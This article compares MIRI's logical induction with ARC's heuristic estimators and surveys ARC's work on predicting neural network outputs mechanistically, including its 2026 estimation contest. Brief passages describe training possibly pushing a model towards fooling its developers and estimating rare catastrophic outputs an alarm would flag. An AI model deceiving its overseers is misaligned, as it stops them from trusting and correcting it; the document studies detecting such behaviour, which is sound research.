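In June 2014 MIRI announced a report by Paul Christiano, then a Berkeley student and a MIRI research associate. *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* proposes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and updates them in response to observations. According to its abstract, the hard part is relaxing logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited powers, while still letting it draw useful inferences and learn correctly from evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues worked on the same problem two years later.

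Theorists at both MIRI and ARC cite the 2014 report, but only in passing. Garrabrant and colleagues group it with Hacking's 1967 proposal, which they criticise for leaving open what to believe before a proof. In their 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, Christiano and colleagues list the report with logical induction among the methods that give a sentence probability 0 only if they find a disproof.

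Mark Xu, who wrote the 2022 paper with Christiano and Eric Neyman, is another personal link between the two theories. He had earlier written an introduction to logical induction for readers without much mathematical training. ARC's theorists therefore knew the older theory well, but heuristic estimators did not necessarily grow out of it. Christiano and his colleagues considered Terence Tao's 2012 blog post on the presumption of independence the most similar earlier work they had found, and a larger group at ARC repeated that judgement in 2024.

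### How likely is the twin prime conjecture?

Both theories' founding papers begin with the same example, the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 17 and 19. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap below 70 million occurs infinitely often between primes, and by 2014 mathematicians had lowered the limit to 246. The next improvement came in the summer of 2026, when the mathematician Stadlmann reached 240 after about two years' work. Three days later, researchers at the company Axiom Math had reached 212 by combining her ideas with a theorem-proving system, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 186. Proving the conjecture requires a limit of 2, and it was still unproved in September 2026, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026).

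Christiano and colleagues start by estimating how many twin primes there are up to some large number $N$. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to $N$ is prime with a probability of about $1/\ln N$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The same goes for the number two places above it. Under the presumption of independence, the expected number of pairs is therefore

$$N \cdot \frac{1}{\ln N} \cdot \frac{1}{\ln N} = \frac{N}{(\ln N)^2}.$$

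For $N$ = 1,000,000 this is about 5,200.

Whether $x$ is prime does in fact affect whether $x + 2$ is prime, in several ways. Every prime $x$ above 2 is odd, so $x + 2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Only one of any three consecutive values of $x$ leaves both $x$ and $x + 2$ free of the factor 3, whereas independence would predict a share of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate should be multiplied by 1/3 ÷ 4/9, or 3/4. For 5 the factor is 15/16, for 7 it is 35/36, and for larger primes it is even closer to 1. Together these corrections raise the original estimate by about 30%, to roughly 6,900. The actual count is 8,169. The estimate is still low mainly because primes are more common among smaller numbers, and allowing for that gives about 8,250. This last adjustment matters less as $N$ grows.

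The expected number of pairs grows without limit. If the pairs are also independent, the conjecture has a probability of 100%. Someone could still overturn this probability by finding another connection, as happened with Fermat's equation for cubes, but number theorists would be very surprised.

Logical induction gives a less definite answer, since its criterion allows any price on any particular day. We also cannot give a logical inductor the argument above, which is not a proof. This is Christiano and colleagues' main objection to treating logical inductors as heuristic estimators, but they add that a logical inductor would eventually learn to rely on such arguments after they have predicted well.

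For example, consider the claim that the number of twin primes between $10^n$ and $2 \times 10^n$ is within 1% of the corrected estimate. This claim is easy to write down for any $n$, but checking it soon becomes infeasible. If the estimate is as good as it seems, the claim is true for every $n$ from some point on, and a long enough count would prove each instance. By the Provability Induction theorem, the price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ then tends to a dollar, long before anyone could finish the count.

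The conjecture itself is harder, because counting pairs cannot prove that there are infinitely many. A logical inductor might still give it a high price if traders had made money backing other similarly supported conjectures that mathematicians later proved. But if the axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, its price must settle strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor might therefore never reach the 100% that ARC's method reaches after a page of reasoning.

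Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper by recalling that Zhang's theorem tempted them to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, and they ask how much their confidence should have risen. An estimator that had already accepted the argument from independence would not change its answer, because it would already give the conjecture a probability of 100%. A logical inductor's change in confidence would depend on how often similar partial results had led to full proofs before.

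The logical inductor does better when experience conflicts with argument. Christiano and colleagues agree that if mathematicians checked prime after prime beyond some point and never found another twin, one should eventually stop betting on the heuristic estimate, however good the argument for it looks. Traders who bet on the pattern of failures would lead a logical inductor to abandon the estimate. An estimator that only subtracted each failed case from its total would keep it, because the expected number of remaining pairs would still be infinite.

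### Inductive and deductive reasoning

Christiano and colleagues describe the difference between the two theories as one between inductive and deductive reasoning. Their main example is a circuit that outputs 1 on each of a thousand random inputs. This test is strong evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1, and in one respect it is better evidence than a heuristic argument, which could leave out an important fact about the circuit. But the test does not show why the circuit behaves this way. The wiring determines certain facts about the circuit, and those facts determine its outputs. Someone reasoning inductively sees the outputs and infers that some such fact must exist, whereas someone reasoning deductively works out the facts from the wiring.

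A test also works equally well on a circuit deliberately scrambled to hide how it works, but a short proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would require unscrambling it first. Christiano and colleagues think a proof's certainty has little to do with why the proof explains things, so they hope an uncertain argument can explain a circuit's behaviour as a proof does.

The use of chance is not the real difference, because a program could choose its thousand inputs with a fixed, complicated formula instead of at random. Its estimates would be just as accurate but would explain no more than before.

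Deductive and inductive reasoning can give very different estimates. Suppose a sum has $2^{256}$ terms, each currently estimated to be 0. Someone calculates a thousand randomly chosen terms and finds that each is 7. Deductively, the estimate of the sum should rise by 7,000, because those terms are part of the sum. Inductively, it should rise to about $7 \times 2^{256}$, because the other terms are probably 7 too. The inductive estimate depends on how the thousand terms were chosen and would be unjustified if someone had searched for sevens. The deductive estimate is valid however they were chosen, but it is practically useless in this case.

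Christiano and colleagues accept that good reasoning needs both induction and deduction. They concentrate on deduction partly because others have worked much more on induction, and partly because they expect deduction to follow simpler general principles. They also want to know why a machine learning system behaves as it does, which a record of its behaviour doesn't reveal. They admit that they cannot formally define the distinction between induction and deduction. Their own definition of a heuristic estimator doesn't enforce it, since a program that only took random samples would qualify.

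By this standard a logical inductor reasons inductively, even though its evidence consists of theorems. One of its traders may well reason deductively, for example by calculating $N/(\ln N)^2$ and betting accordingly, but it gains influence over the prices only by winning bets, so its reasoning matters only through its results. Christiano and colleagues compare logical induction with training a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true. The network might become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to understand what it would have learned, and they could not learn that from a description of the training process.

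"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" suggests that theories of inductive reasoning may help clarify the standards for judging a proposed estimator. It doesn't specify those standards, but one possibility is a test of the estimator's track record. Mathematicians trust the presumption of independence largely because it has worked well in the past, much as a logical inductor comes to trust a successful trader. A theory of how to learn from such a record could define what makes one good. For example, by the Recurring Unbiasedness theorem, a logical inductor has no lasting average bias on any efficiently chosen set of claims. If someone could easily pick out a type of conjecture on which a new estimator was always too confident, that would be a reason to reject the estimator.

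### Expecting to change one's mind

Both theories formalize one such standard, that a reasoner should not be able to predict its own errors. In ordinary probability theory this is a theorem. If a perfect Bayesian expects to be 70% sure of something tomorrow, averaged over everything they might learn, they are already 70% sure today.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a corresponding result called *No Expected Net Update*. It uses the market's expectation of a number between 0 and 1, which is roughly the average of its prices for the claims that the number is above 0, above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on, with the steps becoming finer every day. A future price is such a number. Let $f(n)$ be a day later than $n$, such as $2n$ or $2^n$, and write $\mathbb{E}_n$ for the market's expectation on day $n$. For any sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ that an efficient program can write down,

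$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \Big( P_n(\phi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big] \Big) = 0.$$

This is again because a trader could profit from any lasting difference. Suppose a share in $\phi_n$ costs 60 cents today, but the market's estimate of its price on day $f(n)$ is 70 cents. A trader buys the share for 60 cents and sells, for 70 cents, a bundle of claims that will together pay out the share's price on day $f(n)$. On that day it sells the share and uses the money to cover the bundle, so it makes 10 cents whatever the price is. If such differences kept recurring, the trader could make unlimited money.

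A related theorem, *Self-Trust*, relates a logical inductor's current probabilities to its later prices. Conditional on its price for $\phi_n$ being above 90 cents on day $f(n)$, it already assigns $\phi_n$ a probability of at least about 90%. Both results hold only in the limit, so on any given day a logical inductor may assign a high probability to changing its price later.

In the 2024 paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano and colleagues look for a version that would apply to a single estimate, with no limit involved. Their version replaces the later day with a larger set of arguments. The property they call *iterated estimation* is that, whenever $\Pi'$ is a subset of $\Pi$,

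$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big(\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \Pi),\, \Pi'\big) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \Pi').$$

In their example of the twenty digits from square roots, the estimate after the first calculation is 90.5. At that point, the estimator's prediction for its estimate after receiving the second digit should also be 90.5. The second digit is a 4, which brings the estimate back down to 90, but the estimator can't predict that before it receives the calculation.

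They also propose a stronger property called *error orthogonality*. For any quantities $X$ and $Y$, and any subsets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ of $\Pi$,

$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\Big(\big(Y - \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \Pi)\big)\cdot \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi_1),\; \Pi_2\Big) = 0.$$

The first factor is the error in the estimate of $Y$, and the second is an estimate of $X$ that uses no more information than the estimate of $Y$ does. If the estimator expected the two to be correlated, it could improve its estimate of $Y$ by adding a multiple of its estimate of $X$, so its estimate of $Y$ should already include that adjustment.

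These equations are appealing but have two weaknesses, both of which arise because the estimator has to estimate its own output. First, a programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by having the program recognise questions of this form and return $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \Pi')$, which wouldn't make it reason any better. Second, the equations give little help in finding an estimator, since even the simplest of them contains the estimator's own code. Logical induction avoids the first weakness because its theorems about future prices follow from a criterion that doesn't mention self-knowledge.

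Christiano and colleagues therefore turned to the version that they tested on permanents, which averages the errors over a family of similar problems. Given a probability distribution over the family, an estimator $f$ is *accurate* with respect to some other quantity $X$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0,$$

where the average is an ordinary one over the whole family. If $X$ is always 1, this means that the errors average to zero. If $X$ is $f(Y)$ itself, it means that the errors are uncorrelated with the estimates. For example, let $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator $3c_2$ passes both of these tests. It fails the test for $X = c_1$, because its error is $2c_1$ and anyone who knows $c_1$ can predict it. They prove that an estimator is accurate with respect to $X$ exactly when adding a multiple of $X$ cannot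 reduce its average squared error.

Linear regression meets this requirement, but finding its weights can be very hard. The paper's other test problem, besides permanents, is the average product of several random variables that follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. For four variables, it is a sum with one term for each way of dividing them into pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_1Z_2Z_3Z_4] = \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34} + \Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24} + \Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23},$$

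where $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of $Z_i$ and $Z_j$. For twenty variables there are 654,729,075 terms. An argument in this setting adds up some convenient subset of them. For instance, it might include only the pairings that keep the first four variables together, the next four together, and so on. There are 243 such terms, but a computer can add them up by multiplying five short sums like the one above.

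To combine two of these arguments by regression, an estimator has to know how many terms they share. Christiano and colleagues show that counting the shared terms is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof converts any formula into two sets of pairings that share exactly one pairing for each solution. Sampling gives an approximate count, but their algorithm becomes very slow when the two arguments are almost identical. Their theorem covers only weighted sums, but they conjecture that no efficient method of any kind can combine these arguments with perfect accuracy.

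They think the choice of distribution is perhaps the greatest limitation. Someone who wants an estimate for one particular neural network has no obvious family of similar problems to average over, and different families would give different weights. They still believe a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable in some sense, but they have no formal version that satisfies them.

Logical induction doesn't need a chosen distribution, because its criterion covers every efficient way of selecting sentences and betting on them. Christiano and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who looked for estimates that would seem reasonable to every observer in a large class fixed in advance. A heuristic estimator has to account only for the arguments it receives, and they think this narrower aim may let it handle a much wider range of arguments.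 The estimator also avoids the slow work of guarding against every efficient trader. However, somebody has to find good arguments, and the estimator's running time doesn't include that search.

| | Logical induction | Heuristic estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Object of belief | Every sentence of a formal language, with new prices each day | One precisely defined quantity at a time |
| Source of evidence | Proved sentences, and the traders' past success | Arguments that someone supplies, whether or not they are proofs |
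| Kind of guarantee | Proved, but only in the limit | Meant to hold for each estimate; no known estimator has all six desired properties |
| Cost | Computable, but hopelessly slow | Meant to be low once the arguments are available; finding them costs extra |
| Intended use | Understanding what good reasoning about logic is | Explaining and predicting what neural networks do |

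## Predicting neural networks without running them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could not use the six properties that Christiano and colleagues listed in 2022 to tell how good a partial solution was. In 2025 ARC set itself the measurable goal of estimating a neural network's average output by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the change.

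Running a network many times and averaging the results is hard to beat for most purposes, but it fails when the behaviour is very rare. Suppose a second program raises an alarm when a model's output looks catastrophic, and the developers want to know how often that will happen. If the alarm requires three independent conditions, each of which holds one time in a million, it goes off about once in $10^{18}$ runs, which is too rarely for testing to detect. If the developers can work out that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs.

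ARC expects real networks to have much more complicated structure than this. It wants a program rather than a person to use that structure, so it accepts that the explanation of a network may be as long and unreadable as the network itself.

### The matching sampling principle

Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with architecture $M$ and weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Averaging the output over $N$ random inputs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]/N$. Reducing this error to $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance takes $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. For example, if the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 1/4, and 10,000 runs typically give an error of about half a percentage point.

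The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an analysis of the network can always do as well for the same cost. In the version that ARC stands behind, the network takes a second input $c$, which selects one of many possible questions about it. For every architecture $M$ there should be an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and for every choice of weights $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ that is at most about as long as $\theta$. For every $\varepsilon$, the estimator should then meet three conditions:

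1. *Cost.* It takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
2. *Accuracy.* Its squared error, averaged over random questions, is no larger than that of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

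3. *Method.* It is mechanistic.

ARC added $c$ to stop the estimator from copying its answer from the explanation. The estimator could do this if there were only one question, but the explanation has no room for the answers to many random questions. When the network itself is random, its weights can serve as $c$, and the estimator needs no explanation.

Under the principle, an estimator only has to match the accuracy of sampling, because sometimes little more is possible. Suppose a circuit's output depends on 10 of its input bits in a way that has no further pattern. There are 1,024 settings of those bits, and the only way to learn the average output is to try them. With time for 512 runs, an analyst can try half the settings and guess 1/2 for each of the others. The expected squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, which is not a dramatic improvement. ARC hopes that an estimator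 that always at least matches sampling will be much more accurate than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much more structure. None of ARC's results so far properly tests this.

To use the principle in practice, someone also has to find the explanation $\pi$. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, which adds a program that follows the training run and writes $\pi$ along the way, in about the time that training takes. Training and explaining a model would then take roughly twice as much computation as training alone.

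The conjecture is bold. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* points out that it implies someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet mathematically precise. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) uses the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This excludes the inductive reasoning that Christiano and colleagues had set aside in 2022. The rule also applies to the parts of a model, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, one may not conclude that they are correlated in general. ARC is this strict because training pushes a model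 hard towards looking good to its developers, and possibly towards fooling them.

The post illustrates the rule with a problem from number theory. What share of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, which is about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors? Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so $\lambda(12) = -1$. The quantity to estimate is the average

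$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i),$$

which is 0 if the two kinds of number are equally common.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 randomly chosen numbers and finds that 480 have an even number of prime factors and 520 have an odd number. The values of $\lambda$ then add up to −40.

| | Sampling estimate | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the unchecked numbers | They resemble the checked ones | Each is as likely to be +1 as −1, whatever the checked ones showed |
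| Estimate of $S$ | −40 / 1,000 = −0.04 | −40 / $2^{30}$ ≈ −0.00000004 |
| Estimated share with an even number | 48% | 49.999998% |

Both estimates use the same thousand randomly chosen numbers and differ only in what they divide by.

If $\lambda$ behaves like fair coin tosses, $S$ is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, and the mechanistic estimate is off by about the same amount. The sampling estimate is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times as much. But if 60% of the numbers had an even number of prime factors, sampling would soon reveal it, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until somebody supplied an argument that accounted for the excess. ARC is betting that such an argument would always exist.

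The mechanistic estimate relies on two assumptions: that $\lambda$ averages out to zero, and that its values at different numbers have nothing to do with each other. Mathematicians proved the first long ago. According to a footnote in the post, which dates from June 2026, the second was still unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis gives a bound on the sum. For every $\delta > 0$ there is a constant $C_\delta$ such that, for every $N$,

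$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda(i)\Big| \;\le\; C_\delta\, N^{1/2+\delta}.$$

The average of $\lambda$ therefore shrinks almost as fast as the average of $N$ coin tosses would. This is good support for an estimate near zero when $N$ is large, but getting a figure for $2^{30}$ requires working out the constant.

The footnote goes too far, because a small sum doesn't make the individual values independent. The partial sums of +1, −1, +1, −1, … never exceed 1, yet each term determines the next. The values of $\lambda$ are also connected. Doubling a number adds exactly one prime factor, so $\lambda(2i) = -\lambda(i)$ for every $i$, and checking $i$ also gives the answer for $2i$. A good estimator should use this once someone points it out. Here it would hardly matter, since the doubles of a thousand numbers would change the estimate of $S$ by less than a millionth.

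### Results for random networks

ARC's first results under the new goal involve no training. Take $k$ random planes through the centre of a sphere in $n$ dimensions, and pick one side of each. The problem is to find the probability that a random point on the sphere is on the chosen side of every plane. Each plane works like an artificial neuron that fires on half of all inputs. If landing on the chosen side of each plane were an independent event, the probability would be $2^{-k}$.

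ARC's algorithm improves on this by taking the planes one at a time. It keeps an approximate formula for whether a point has passed every test so far. After each plane, it replaces the formula with the best-fitting polynomial of low degree, and at the end it calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. The permitted degree is the largest $d$ for which $n^d \le 1/\varepsilon^2$. In 100 dimensions, for example, the computation needed to test a million random points allows degree 3.

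The algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC has extended it to other averages of products of random functions, including the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula and the permanent of a matrix of random +1s and −1s. These extensions are useful mathematical exercises, but nobody could use them to learn anything about an AI system.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest standard kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to every result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the experiments of *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, each network's weights are random, but the estimator receives them and has to predict that network's average outputs over independent, normally distributed inputs.

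The method is cumulant propagation, which ARC had proposed in 2022 for circuits that add and multiply. It works through the network layer by layer:

1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. The cumulants of a layer's weighted sums follow exactly from the cumulants of the numbers that go into them.
3. ReLU distorts the distribution. The algorithm approximates its effect with polynomials suited to a normal distribution, keeps the largest terms, and calculates approximate cumulants for the results.
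4. After the last layer, the estimated means are the answer.

Let $n$ be the number of neurons in each layer and $K$ the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. Setting $K = 1$ tracks little more than averages, and $K = 2$ adds covariances. The squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the network gets wider. This depends on a correction for each neuron's relation to itself. A rough approximation is enough for two different neurons, which are usually only weakly correlated, but a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself. When the researchers removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

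For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the algorithm is provably faster than sampling by a factor of about $n$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, so ReLU had to be tested by experiment. The experiments used five networks for each setting, each 256 neurons wide, and took the average of about 17 billion runs as the right answer. With two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

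These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method does less well when compared on running time, because most of that time is spent on minor operations that the researchers have not yet optimised.

The method is most impressive on rare events. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's value is above 3, and estimated how often it is. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. For events rarer than about one in 5,700, sampling with that budget is less accurate than always estimating the probability as zero. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true probability for events as rare as one in 570,000, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tried down to probabilities of roughly one in 50 million.

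ARC has published the code, so anyone can run this procedure with a feasible amount of computation. But it isn't yet a practical tool, because networks with random weights don't do anything useful and no developer needs to know how often they misbehave. Some random networks also remain unsolved. ARC considers recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, much harder than MLPs, and thinks solving them might be major progress towards the whole principle.

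### The 2026 contest

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on these algorithms. ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts online competitions. Contestants wrote a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs. In the two main phases, each program could use about as much computation as 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

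| Round | Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width | Best-performing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Apparently third-order cumulant propagation, combined with small trained networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Mostly variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | No results public by early December 2026 |

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is the fullest account of Phase 1. Its author, a participant, surveyed the other entrants' write-ups with the help of a language model. Many of the strongest published entries ran the network on 66,048 directions spread very evenly over a sphere, an arrangement called a Kerdock design. They also saved time by skipping neurons that never fired in a trial run. One entrant proved that, for the average very wide random network, no other fixed set of that size could reduce the expected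 error by more than about 0.02%, as long as every direction counts positively. These programs use the weights, but their estimates still rely on untried directions resembling the tried ones, so they are not mechanistic by ARC's rule.

An entrant called Team Puffi produced the best new mechanistic method in the survey. It compresses the fourth-order cumulants into at most four patterns per layer instead of tracking each one. On 30 test networks, its squared error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method, and it used about one two-hundredth of the fourth-order method's computation. Its squared error was still about eight times that of Kerdock sampling on the same networks.

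To measure how much such methods could improve, another entrant gave a program the true values of the quantities it would normally estimate. Even with the exact mean and covariance for every layer, the program would have come only about fifth. Cumulants did help as a supplement to sampling. Team Puffi's stronger entry was a sampling program that corrected its final answer using an analytic estimate for the ninth layer. This correction reduced its squared error by about 18%.

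The Phase 1 result is some evidence against ARC's expectation about which algorithms are best, but it does not refute the matching sampling principle. Entrants may have failed to find the estimator in six weeks even if it exists, and under the principle it only has to match ordinary random sampling, not the best sampling scheme anyone can design.

Depth is the likely reason. ARC's researchers conjecture that the squared error of cumulant propagation is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. This ratio was 1/64 in the four-layer networks where the method easily beat sampling. In Phase 1 it was 1/8, which makes the bound 512 times as large for $K = 3$. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry compared formulas with sampling on networks of many sizes and found that sampling overtook formulas at about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide,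 but only beyond 48 layers in networks 1,024 neurons wide.

Phase 2 returned to a ratio of 1/64. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers changed the shape to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, although they still expected 16 layers to be a challenge. A win for mechanistic methods in Phase 2 would therefore count for less than a win in Phase 1 would have. Submissions closed on 17 October, and a participant on the contest's forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

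The contest also showed that the new goal, unlike earlier ones, produces a score that AI systems can use to test thousands of ideas. ARC encouraged entrants to use these systems. Language models ran most of the experiments in nearly all the late write-ups, and one person produced an 82-page report without ever opening a code editor. A score can also reward the wrong thing. Near the end of Phase 1, the organisers removed the two leading entries, whose results no published method could account for.

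### Results for trained networks

Training makes a network useful, but it also breaks the methods that work on random networks. ARC first worked on trained networks before it adopted the matching sampling principle, when Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied small language models. They tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular unlikely output on random prompts. One approach searched for prompts that lead to the output, then corrected for having searched. Another extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, reports that methods based on the model's internal activity beat naive sampling but did not beat searching for prompts.

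This result is the closest of ARC's results to a practical tool. The models were real, though small, and the procedure gave information about them that the same number of ordinary runs could not. But searching would have been a better way to get that information. The extrapolation also starts from a sample of the model's behaviour, so it would not satisfy ARC's current rule.

ARC has also used cumulant propagation to train networks. Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a program can adjust the weights to improve the estimated performance. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network, 8 neurons wide, to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide without running either on any examples. This worked, but ordinary training did slightly better with the same amount of computation. The researchers suggest this may be because their guarantees apply only to random weights,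 and the small network's weights stop being random as it learns. If the method worked throughout training, it might be used to teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training examples. So far it has been used to train only toy networks.

The difficulty is easiest to see in a network with a single, very wide hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and only the second layer's are trained. Cumulant propagation ignores high-order cumulants because they are small in random networks. Training the second layer can make them large, and the ignored terms may then matter most.

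The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed to deal with this by writing the network as a polynomial in its inputs and supplying the coefficients as the explanation $\pi$. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the explanation has room for all the coefficients, and ARC believes that a program could learn them during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from them. When the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to do this by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC had only a partial solution in 2025. It also had no general solution to the problem of random planes once a learning algorithm chooses the planes.

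Progress since then has been mostly on random networks. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* still listed trained networks as a key challenge. The idea is to divide a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that existing methods can handle. In June, the Alignment Research Center described its thinking about how to find and record such structure as half-baked, because it did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. In the same post, it warned that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". As of mid-November, the newest entry listed on the center's blog was from June.

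Real systems add a further problem, which is that nobody has a formula for their inputs, such as what people type into a chatbot. The experiments on random networks use inputs from a known formula. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from examples, on the grounds that nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good. For instance, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, a program can estimate the mean from examples and then analyse the network mechanistically. ARC has spent very little time on harder cases.

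AlgZoo, a collection of networks that ARC trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, shows that even tiny networks are still hard to predict without running them. One of them reads ten numbers, has 432 parameters, and is right about 95% of the time. Running it 10,000 times would measure that accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point. ARC only partly understood the network, and asked whether anyone could derive the accuracy mechanistically.

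Christiano, discussing his return to ARC later in 2026, wrote that the group could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He doubted that any other approach to interpreting networks could explain them either. Large language models have billions of times as many parameters as the AlgZoo models.

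## Whether explanations exist and can be found

ARC's programme could also fail for reasons unrelated to logical induction. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks the programme's success depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he gives less than even odds.

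Here, a computational phenomenon is anything surprising that happens when a program runs. For example, simulated billiard balls may gather on one side of the table, or a search method that should work 1% of the time may work 99% of the time. Christiano points out that in nearly every such case, people eventually understood the result well enough to predict it approximately by analysis. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, but he believes language models differ only in being far more complicated.

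His hope about how hard explanations are to find also comes from history. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Developers now find much more complicated phenomena by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, so perhaps gradient descent could find the explanations too. The historical record probably makes this idea look stronger than it is, because patterns that nobody could explain are less likely to end up in textbooks.

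Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. Those goals are to explain models trained on real-world data automatically and efficiently, and to answer questions about them that sampling cannot. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. These figures are his personal judgements. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at roughly zero.

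### Why mathematicians expect reasons

The belief that explanations exist comes from mathematics. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asks why mathematicians are so confident that every digit appears equally often in π, when they have no proof and cannot even rule out that every digit after some point is a 0 or a 1. He answers that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he could imagine would make the bias visible within the first million digits. People had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding a bias. His general rule, which he calls the no-coincidence principle, is that if something happens in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

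One of his examples is the number

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is so close to a whole number that we would expect this by chance only about once in a trillion times. The explanation is that it equals $640320^3 + 744$ plus a series of tiny terms. Those terms also explain why it is not exactly whole.

Gowers tentatively adds that greater coincidences are, on average, easier to explain. If this were true of neural networks, it would give some reason to expect both that explanations exist and that they are not too difficult to find.

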